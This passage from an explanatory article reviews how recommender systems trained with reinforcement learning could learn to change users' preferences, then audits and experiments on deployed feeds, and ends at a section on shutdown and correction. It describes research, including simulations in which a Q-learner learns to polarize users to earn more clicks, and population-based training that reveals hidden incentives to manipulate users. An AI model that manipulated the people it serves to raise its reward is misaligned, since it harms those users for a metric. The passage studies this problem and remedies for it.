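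A similar model decided when to notify the administrators of Facebook pages. Its training data spanned several weeks, compared with 4 to 10 hours for the YouTube reward, so that it could identify administrators who would stay active in the long run if they received alerts. Of these systems, it has the clearest record of optimizing for people's return over weeks, although the feed might seem a more likely place for such long-term optimization.

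Facebook also used Horizon to choose the picture quality of streaming 360-degree videos and to filter suggestions from M, an assistant in the Messenger app. The announcement mentioned video recommendations only as something Facebook was exploring. In October 2019 the company made Horizon part of a broader toolkit, and *Open sourcing ReAgent, a platform for reasoning systems* (2019) reported that the toolkit was making tens of billions of decisions a day. The toolkit included simpler methods as well as RL, so this is not a count of long-horizon decisions. The examples were notifications on Facebook and Instagram and sticker suggestions in the News Feed. RL probably wasn't ranking the posts themselves, at least not with this platform, because a company promoting its RL software would have had good reason to mention it.

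### The press account of "Reinforce"

Most people who heard about the YouTube system learned of it from The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (June 2019). The article follows Caleb Cain, a young West Virginian man who was drawn into far-right politics while watching YouTube and later left the movement. It describes an AI "known as Reinforce" as "a kind of long-term addiction machine", designed to expand users' tastes and get them to watch many more videos.

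The reporter, Kevin Roose, had found a recording of a conference talk in which Minmin Chen, the lead author of the REINFORCE paper, described the system. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm*, the video had fewer than a thousand views, and Roose asked experts to translate the jargon. The article reports that Chen called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had increased sitewide views by nearly 1%. She also said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state".

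Much of this is right. YouTube trained the model on cumulative engagement, and a spokesman confirmed to the newspaper that the company had put reinforcement learning into its recommender. Other parts don't fit the technical record. "Reinforce" was the name of the training algorithm, not of a new kind of AI, and "long-term" meant hours. The article also doesn't mention that the model supplied candidates to a separate ranker. The paper reports a 0.53% rise in videos viewed in one test and a 0.16% fall in another, so the "nearly 1%" is more likely to be the 0.85% gain in viewing time, unless Chen was describing a later measurement.

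Her remark about leading users to a different state is harder to interpret. In RL, "state" means whatever summarizes the user at a given moment, and any video someone watches changes it. But she contrasted leading users to a different state with recommending familiar content, so she probably meant at least that the system could broaden what people watched.

YouTube's own correction was also incomplete. The spokesman disputed that the launch was the most successful in two years and said that RL was meant to make recommendations more accurate by removing a bias towards popular content. The second claim fairly describes the off-policy weight, which nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the top ranks, but it omits the model's objective. The model was optimizing J, a sum of rewards for user activity, and the weight corrects an estimate of how to increase J.

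The article's chronology also limits what Cain's story can show about RL. According to the newspaper, his conversion was complete by the November 2016 election. If Chen meant that the system had beaten every other launch of the previous two years, it launched after about February 2017. The recommendations that drew Cain in would then have come from earlier systems, and the left-wing videos that helped draw him out began to appear in 2018, around the time of the launch or after it. One person's viewing history can't establish that RL had either effect.

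### Where the technique stood by 2026

YouTube has since brought long-term objectives closer to the final choice of videos. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, mainly at Google, 2024) describes a deployed system that uses the usual short-term predictions about each video to choose a slate that maximizes long-term user satisfaction. Earlier work mostly tuned the settings of a hand-designed scoring formula. The new system learns how to combine the predictions, so software now does part of the search that the company had done slowly through A/B tests. Engineers still have to decide what counts as satisfaction and how to trade it off against other objectives.

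YouTube also changed how it generates candidates. Tandon (2025), in the talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, explained how the company adapts Gemini, Google's family of large language models, to recommend videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes the method in detail. Each video gets a "semantic ID", a short sequence of codes derived from its content, and videos that people often watch together tend to get similar codes. Engineers continue training an existing language model on an equal mix of watch histories and video descriptions. The model can then produce the codes of a video the user may want next, just as it would produce the next words of a sentence. More than 95% of the IDs it produces correspond to real videos. By October 2025, YouTube was using the system in production for both long and short videos.

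Using a more capable model did not make the training more far-sighted. In the final stage, the engineers train the model to predict videos that users clicked, with the loss

L = −Σₜ r(user, v) · log P(codeₜ | context, history, earlier codes)

where v is the clicked video and r is a reward that engineers design by hand. Reducing this loss raises the probability of a clicked video in proportion to its reward. That is the form of the REINFORCE update without the off-policy weight, and it resembles the training of the control model in the 2019 off-policy test. Whether the model looks ahead therefore depends on whether r counts anything that happens after the view. He and colleagues describe r only as a reward for each click that should reflect the user's experience, and they call the method supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. They contrast it with OneRec, another generative video recommender,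 whose developers did use RL, with a separate model to estimate the reward.

According to *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026), predicting immediate responses such as clicks, purchases and watch time is still the dominant approach in industrial recommenders.

Systems that train on satisfaction have to estimate it from behaviour. *SaFRO* (2026), which applies RL to short-video search, rejects clicks as superficial and return visits as too noisy and too slow. It instead trains its reward model on signals from each search. If the user rewords the query, the search counts as a failure and receives no reward. The developers decide how far to trust each training example by looking at how much the user clicked and watched afterwards.

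## When a recommender has an incentive to change its users

A recommender has an incentive to change its users only if it is optimized for later clicks as well as the next one. A recommendation can then increase total clicks by changing what the user wants afterwards. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that social media algorithms were already changing users in this way, with grave political results.

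### Russell's argument and its premises

Companies typically design these algorithms, Russell wrote, to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. An algorithm can do this by presenting items the user likes, but Russell thought another method was more effective: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm can raise click-through by making users more extreme. In an aside that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell allowed that die-hard centrists might also have a favourite category of article, though he found it hard to imagine what it would be.

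The argument applies to a particular recommender only if five things are true of it:

1. Its objective counts clicks over some period, and not just the next one.
2. What it shows people changes what they click on later in that period.
3. The changed users click more often, as well as more predictably.
4. The clicks gained later outweigh those lost by showing something less attractive now.
5. The training data contain enough evidence of all this for the learning algorithm to pick it up.

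The passage in the book doesn't specify a time period, since click-through could mean a single click. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says explicitly that the algorithms manipulate people in pursuit of a "long-term objective". His research centre had publicly made a similar assumption. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) says the article blames "adaptive reinforcement learning" in news feeds, together with bots, for a rise in political radicalism. In 2019, "adaptive reinforcement learning" described one part of YouTube's recommender better than it described Facebook's feed.

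A recommender that maximizes clicks benefits from changing its users only if it can then find items they are more likely to click. Making users more predictable is not enough, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

zdgroff (2021) questioned the last two premises in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, and asked for data. The poster accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. Changing people is hard, the poster argued, so any gain from it would probably be indistinguishable from noise or much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. One commenter countered that if preferences are malleable and algorithms can detect this, the pressure towards Russell's outcome is strong, and that both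 conditions probably hold.

Another participant, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. Extreme political content gets clicks now, so a click-maximizer shows it, the people who watch it become more extreme, and they then click on more of it. This explanation requires recommendations to affect people, but it doesn't require the system to gain from the effect. An outsider looking at one user's history would see the same drift in either case. To tell the explanations apart, reallyeli suggested giving the algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click on and one they are less likely to click on but that polarizes those who do.

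### A two-step example

Suppose a system makes two recommendations to the same person. Users click on item A with probability 0.5 at each step. They click on item B with probability 0.4 the first time, but seeing B changes them, and they click on it with probability 0.8 the next time. With γ as the discount on the second step, the expected reward for showing the same item twice is

A: 0.5 + 0.5γ
B: 0.4 + 0.8γ

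B has the higher total when 0.3γ is more than 0.1, that is, when γ is above 1/3. A myopic system, with γ at 0, picks A. At 0.9 the totals are 0.95 for A and 1.12 for B, so a system with that discount picks B, giving up a tenth of a click now for a user who clicks more later.

The arithmetic is the same whether B is a conspiracy video or the first lesson of a Spanish course. The simpler explanation would apply if the initial click rate for B were only slightly higher. If users clicked on B with probability 0.6 the first time, a myopic system would also show it, and users would change in the same way without the system having any incentive to change them.

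### Incentives that a learner can miss

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning algorithm acts on such an incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A feed can cause it by changing what its users like. It can also drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict, which improves its accuracy without changing anyone's mind. Krueger and colleagues don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision warning, for example, is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the data the system later receives.

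They distinguish several things that people conflate when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is revealed to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from one that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the two-step example, an incentive to show B is present when both steps are counted, but it stays hidden from a learner that sees only one. Companies may unknowingly rely on the incentive staying hidden, and a seemingly harmless change in the training method could then reveal it.

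Krueger and colleagues built very small test problems to find out which methods do that. The first problem is a prediction task with two targets and no inputs. Both targets are random with mean 0. A hidden state sets the first target's variance to zero if the previous prediction for the second target was above 0.5, and to σ² otherwise. The second target's variance is always 1. The learner's loss is its squared error.

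The intended solution is to predict 0 for both targets. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second target adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on that step, but makes the first target perfectly predictable on the next. If σ² is 1, a learner that always does this has a total expected loss of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for one that always predicts 0. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error, so it doesn't learn this strategy and passes the test.

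Adding population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, changed the result even though the loss function stayed the same. After a set number of steps, the method replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%, then varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners that happen to have made their own task easier have lower losses, so the method copies them. With large populations, this often produced predictions above 0.5 for the second target. Copying more frequently also made failure more likely.

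A second test used reinforcement learning with γ set to 0. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Each round, it gains 1 point if it cooperated in the previous round, loses half a point if it cooperates now, and loses another half-point whatever it does. A myopic agent should defect, because defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, even though always defecting averages −0.5 and always cooperating averages 0. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube adapted, on its own, the agent defected, but population-based training again led to cooperation.

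Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without an outer loop, learning to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The agent seldom switched actions, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0 points, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. It therefore credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one. The failure depended on a particular starting condition, without which the agent always defected, so this is weaker evidence than the population results. It still shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

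The paper proposes a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through parallel copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment easier moves on before it can benefit, and the next learner gets the advantage instead. In both test problems, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the ordinary algorithms, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and copying was very frequent.

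The last experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article a user would click on. Showing a topic always increased the user's interest in it, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the user base changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly all of the audience. Some of the extra drift could have come from better predictions, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. The population-trained ones still caused more change above 60% accuracy, but they caused less below it.

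Context swapping did not work here. The copies of the environment started with the same users but diverged, so a recommender that moved between them met audiences that required different behaviour. Swapping mainly interfered with learning under ordinary training and had no clear effect on the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues also stress that the simulation was built so that its users change. The experiment shows that a training method can increase such change, but it did not measure how easily real readers change.

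A/B testing at a platform resembles the outer loop in these experiments, because the company keeps whichever version of a feed gets better results, and those results may come partly from changes in its users. The resemblance is loose, because population-based training copies the whole network many times during training, while a platform mostly chooses between a few settings. Krueger and colleagues also say that methods such as Bayesian optimization, which Facebook used, give the outer loop less control. A platform could imitate context swapping by moving users between test versions every day, but then it couldn't see which version brings people back, which is often the purpose of the test.

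### User tampering

Krueger and colleagues used a simple network and an unusual training method. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) looked for the same problem in the kind of RL that recommender researchers use. They use "user tampering" to mean a system manipulating a user's opinions through its recommendations as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

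Their analysis uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for decisions and rewards. They explain what it has to contain with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the interests that recorded behaviour doesn't capture, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call θ. Because reading can change a person's interests, the diagram contains the path

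recommendation → θ at the next step → later clicks → later reward

If a variable lies on a path from an agent's decision to its reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable, meaning that its choice can affect the reward through it. User tampering is learnable if the agent has this incentive on the user's preferences, θ, and some change in θ would raise the expected reward. The system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

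This second definition distinguishes Russell's explanation from reallyeli's. With γ at 0.9, the system in the two-step example shows B, but it would show A if seeing B didn't change people, so it is exploiting user tampering. A system that shows B because users click on it with probability 0.6 from the start would show B either way, so by this definition it isn't exploiting user tampering, even though its users change just as much. The definition is difficult to apply in practice because nobody can retrain a real recommender on people whom recommendations don't affect.

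The definition is also broad enough to cover a system that shows someone the first episode of a series because they will then want the second. In the forum discussion, zdgroff had excluded such cases, arguing that introducing people to a channel differs from changing what they want. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their definition can't separate the two.

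To test whether an algorithm would learn to tamper with its users, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earns the recommender one point, and the discount factor γ is 0.999, so even the last click counts almost in full. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each time this user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which seeing a lot of content from the other side made people more partisan, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

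Under these rules, polarizing the user can increase clicks substantially. With a factor of 1.1, seven right-wing posts would bring the strong left user to the 75% ceiling. Those seven posts would get about 0.7 clicks, and the 23 left-wing posts that followed would get about 17, for a total of about 18. Showing only left-wing posts would get 12.

The Q-learning system learned a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing posts, even though these users were unlikely to click on them, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it used much the same strategy for users whose starting preferences had not occurred in training. Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't train the comparison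 policy that their definition requires, but the centrist user serves as a rough substitute. Opposing content had no effect on that user in the simulation, and the system recommended what the user already liked.

A crude rule that recommended posts at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much reward as the tampering algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider the result more worrying for this reason, because the algorithm kept settling on tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. The similar rewards also give reason to doubt that a real system would find the strategy, since a small advantage is hard to detect among millions of noisy clicks. The crude rule also polarized users a little by accident, since about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing source.

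The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because a deep network might have ended up with a safe policy even if tampering earned more reward. The simulation therefore shows what the best policy looks like when users are this easy to polarize, but not whether an industrial system would reach it.

### Penalizing the shift or removing the incentive

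Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues proposed in 2022 that companies estimate how a new recommender will shift its users' preferences before they deploy it. Engagement metrics can't measure this shift, because a system that completely overwrote somebody's preferences would score well as long as the person kept clicking. Carroll's team trained a model of users on records of past behaviour and used it to predict how preferences would develop under a given recommender. They compared this prediction with how preferences would have developed without a recommender, and penalized the recommender for the difference during training.

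In the two-step example, B raises the chance of a later click on B by 0.4. With γ at 0.9, B's lead over A is 0.17, so the system would choose A if the penalty exceeded 0.425 per unit of change. The method depends heavily on the baseline, because nobody observes how a person who uses a feed every day would have developed without it. The team tested the method on simulated users, so CITRIS, a University of California research institute, went too far when it announced that the study had revealed that certain recommenders "try to manipulate" their users.

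Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried instead to remove the incentive. Their method designates parts of the environment, such as the user's preferences, that the agent should not use as a means to reward. It then trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through those parts. In the two-step example, this means scoring B as if its click probability stayed at 0.4. B then earns 0.4 + 0.4γ, less than A for every value of γ.

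The two remedies give different results when an item is already popular. Suppose users click on an item with probability 0.6 now and 0.8 after it has changed them. Even if the system gets no credit for the change, the item still beats A, so the system shows it and the users change anyway. A large enough penalty for changing users would block it. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer systems with no incentive to change people over systems with an incentive to keep them as they are, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

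A related idea is to fix a model of the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, rather than for actual engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the system would then poorly serve users who became interested in politics on their own, because it would keep recommending as if they hadn't. To avoid this, a designer has to distinguish changes the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an open problem. They suggest combining several models, training the one that represents the user without RL and using RL only on behalf of others, such as content creators.

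### The dispute over agency

Several of the arguments above describe a system as if it had a strategy. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, thought recommenders differed in this respect from the AI systems that worried him. He wrote that the core feature of alignment is that a system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations it hasn't seen before, and that recommender systems don't do this.

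Ivan Vendrov, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on aligning recommenders, called this the real crux. He granted that few recommenders were trained with RL, but said their share was growing, and he was sure that RL-trained recommenders could devise and carry out "complex novel sequences of actions" in pursuit of an objective. Their environment also constantly presents new situations, unlike the toy environments that alignment researchers commonly used. In the comments below the essay, Shah asked, "How do you know that?" To him, most RL systems he knew of seemed better described as repeating what had worked well in the past. He thought the exceptions might be the very largest projects, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

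YouTube's published account of its REINFORCE model supports Shah's view of how the system chose videos. Training raised the probability of recommending videos that had led to more viewing in similar situations, which is close to literally repeating what worked. The model did not search through possible futures before making a recommendation. Vendrov was right that the situations were often new, since few users share exactly the same history. A neural network can respond to a history that was not in its training data, but that falls short of composing a new plan.

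Russell's argument doesn't require a plan, however. SamClarke pointed out in the forum discussion that if changing users is a good way to reduce the loss, it doesn't matter whether the model does so intentionally. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, for example, the Q-learner had no model of the user and looked nothing up in advance, yet its behaviour went through three phases that resemble a plan. It learned this behaviour by trying many sequences on simulated users and repeating the ones that earned the most clicks.

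A system that learns by repetition can only find strategies whose rewards appear in its records, so the reward horizon matters. YouTube's model counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. If the second step of the two-step example comes later the same evening, the system can credit B with the extra click. If it comes the next morning, γ is effectively 0 and the system prefers A. Thirty eight-minute videos would take four hours, so a sequence like the one in the simulation could fit inside the window, but only if a person's politics could shift within an evening. If the shift took months, the model would get no credit for its later stages, except for any extra viewing within each session.

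The records were a further limit within those hours, because YouTube's training method assumed that the rest of a session would go much as it had under the older recommenders. Suppose those recommenders followed B with B in a share q of cases and with A otherwise. B's credited value is then 0.4 + γ(0.5 + 0.3q), which beats A's only if qγ is above 1/3. With γ at 0.9, the older systems would have had to repeat B at least 37% of the time. That is plausible, because most recommenders show people more of what they have just watched. But a myopic ranker made the final choice of videos, and it would have preferred A at the first step.

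Other systems did use longer horizons. A commenter replying to zdgroff cited Facebook's use of RL for notifications as a reason for more concern, but couldn't tell whether a myopic method would have done equally well. The version for page administrators, which used several weeks of data, could have learned to make people check Facebook more often, but it had hardly any means of changing their politics because it only decided whether to send an alert.

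## What experiments and audits found about deployed feeds

People who worry about what feeds do to users may be making any of three claims. The selection claim is that feeds favour content that users would not endorse on reflection. The influence claim is that feeds change what users believe or want. The learning claim, which is Russell's, is that recommenders learned to change users because doing so increased the objective they were optimizing. A story like Caleb Cain's can seem to support all three.

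Researchers can test selection by asking people whether they want to see what their feed shows them. They can test influence only by giving some people a different feed and comparing the groups afterwards. An effect on users would not establish learning, since a myopic ranker can change people too. Testing learning would require comparing the recommender with one trained to ignore later clicks.

### Two audits of YouTube in 2019

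Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, examined more than 72 million comments on 349 channels for evidence that users moved toward the far right. They compared large media channels with three political groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ, the "Alt-lite" of right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists, and the openly white-supremacist "Alt-right". Among people who commented on a few Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3% had started out commenting only on Alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. The share who came from media channels did not exceed 6% in any year.

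These percentages describe where Alt-right commenters came from, not how many viewers of milder channels went on to the Alt-right. They also don't show that the recommender led anyone to Alt-right channels. Hosts in these groups interviewed and debated one another, so viewers could have followed a guest from one channel to the next.

To examine the recommender itself, the team collected over two million video recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who follows five suggestions at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, a viewer following suggested channels reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 tries. A viewer following suggested videos reached one about once in 2,000 tries. The figure for videos is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the large majority of suggestions, which led to channels outside the data.

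Four months later, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, claimed to have refuted the radicalization claims. They recorded the recommendations YouTube showed alongside videos from 816 political channels and estimated how much traffic these sent from one kind of channel to another. White-identitarian and conspiracy channels received almost none of this traffic. Mainstream outlets gained the most, and Fox News received more than half of the recommendations to partisan right-wing channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm actively discourages viewers from visiting extremist content.

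The two audits' findings on recommendations differed less than their conclusions suggest, since neither found many recommended videos that led to the far right. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues based their case for radicalization mainly on the commenters, and said that their data on recommendations were too limited for bold claims. The studies also classified channels differently. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues placed Joe Rogan's podcast in the Intellectual Dark Web, a supposed gateway to extremism, while Ledwich and Zaitsev placed it in a group critical of "social justice" politics and stressed the range of his guests.

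Neither team had data from logged-in users. Ledwich and Zaitsev used an account with no viewing history and thought it unlikely that YouTube treated other accounts very differently, though they had noticed that recommendations became more specific with each video watched. McCann replied in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that their results apply only to people who are new to the site. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) makes a similar objection to later audits and recommends using automated accounts that first watch a series of videos. Such accounts can isolate the recommender's contribution, but they can't show which suggestions a person would accept.

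Both teams also collected their data on recommendations in 2019, the year YouTube began demoting borderline content. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that YouTube might have promoted Alt-right videos more widely before then, the period relevant to Cain.

### Following real viewers

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) addressed the problem of personalization by paying 1,181 American adults to install a browser extension. Between July and December 2020, it recorded the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside each video. The team used lists from earlier research to label channels as "extremist" or "alternative", a milder category that included Rogan, who accounted for over a fifth of the viewing time in that category.

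Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel produced 85% of the views.

Many of these viewers had held hostile views for some time. Most participants had answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey, and the team used the answers to predict viewing in 2020. The model predicted 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest score on hostile sexism and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The videos people watched in 2020 can't have caused attitudes they held in 2018, although videos they watched before 2018 might have.

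The team counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants (1% if only extremist channels are counted). But when people were already watching an extremist video, 41% of the suggestions beside it led to another one.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox, so it missed the phone app. Their definition also leaves out subscribers, even those who first found the channel through a recommendation. And the people most open to persuasion may have been radicalized before 2019.

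Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied browsing data from more than 300,000 users between 2016 and 2019, which covers more of that earlier period. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, people who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to read similar material elsewhere. The researchers found that 36% of far-right views followed another video, while nearly 55% came from outside links, searches or the YouTube homepage. They took this as evidence that recommendations did not play a dominant role, but a recommender also fills the homepage, so the 36% understates the recommender's role. They also found that radical videos became less common the longer people kept watching, which is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

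According to The Markup, a New York University study of YouTube in 2020 found that the algorithm pushed most users into an increasingly narrow ideological range but did not lead them to extremist content.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

The best evidence on selection comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Russell's research centre at Berkeley funded the work. In February 2023, the team collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary.

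| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", political tweets only | −0.18 |

The selection claim therefore holds for political tweets but narrowly fails for tweets in general. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what they wanted from political content.

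Milli and colleagues also re-sorted about twenty tweets per person by how much that person had said they wanted to see each one. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. On reflection, people may endorse some of the content that critics of engagement ranking want removed.

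Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported similar selection on X (formerly Twitter). In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

### Experiments that changed the feed

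During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on consenting users. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological order. These people spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their hostility to the other party, which political scientists call affective polarization, did not change significantly over a period of up to three months.

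In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Another experiment removed reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about YouTube in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

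The Meta experiments all removed something from the feeds of people who had used the standard version, often for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. Turning the algorithm off had little effect on political attitudes, much as on Facebook.

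According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They also began following conservative activists, and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. This helps explain why switching it off can appear to have no effect, because the accounts people followed under the algorithm still supply their chronological feed.

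The result has limits. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that 76% of participants already used the algorithmic feed, so only about 1,200 people started on the chronological one. Those people had switched away from X's default and may not be typical. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on party identification or affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities.

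Other teams have changed the ranking rather than replaced it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They showed 1,256 participants either more or fewer of these posts for ten days. Participants who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to three years of ordinary change in the population. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last.

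*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users recruited by survey companies in 2024. The researchers specified ten outcomes in advance and detected changes in three: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time. They detected no change in the others, which included mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence.

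Together, these experiments support a modest version of the influence claim. Ranking can change some opinions and feelings within weeks, but the effects depend on the platform, what the new ranking does, and what people were using before.

These experiments also miss one way that feeds could influence people, for the same reason that Facebook's own comparison did. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what everyone can see. The Polish party that turned negative after Facebook's 2018 change is an example.

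### Whether systems learned to change users

None of these studies tested the learning claim. When zdgroff asked the Effective Altruism Forum for evidence of it in April 2021, respondents offered little beyond Facebook's paper on notifications. One linked to an article on whether YouTube radicalizes people, which another participant considered irrelevant. Another linked to stories about people whom Fox News had transformed. zdgroff replied that these were mostly anecdotes, and that television seems to change people through long exposure, which a recommender could match only by getting someone to watch many videos.

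Evidence since then hasn't settled the matter. The X experiment found a lasting change in people's politics, which might increase engagement later. But in April 2023, three months before the experiment began, Twitter's ranker was scoring tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replies and retweets. If X still used roughly the same method that summer, a system that mostly optimized for immediate engagement shifted people's politics without having learned that this could increase engagement later.

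Two other results count weakly against the claim. YouTube's REINFORCE model counted only a few hours of viewing, so if it had learned to radicalize people, radical videos should have become more common late in a session. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found the opposite, though they averaged over many users and included years before the model's launch. And if *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is right that platforms can reduce polarization without losing engagement, polarizing people increases engagement less than Russell supposed, at least on average and over a few months.

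YouTube came closest to a direct test in 2019, when Ie and colleagues tried a long-horizon ranker there. Comparing how viewers' interests changed under the new and old rankers would have shown whether the longer horizon made the ranker change people more, but they reported only engagement.

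## Applying shutdown and correction concepts to a feed

Between 2014 and 2016, alignment researchers released three papers on how to keep an AI system open to correction when it might have a reason to avoid being switched off. YouTube's engineers could replace a recommender model whenever they liked, so they did not have this problem. The papers' ideas fit a feed better when the viewer is trying to correct it, or when the company is what needs correcting.

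### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

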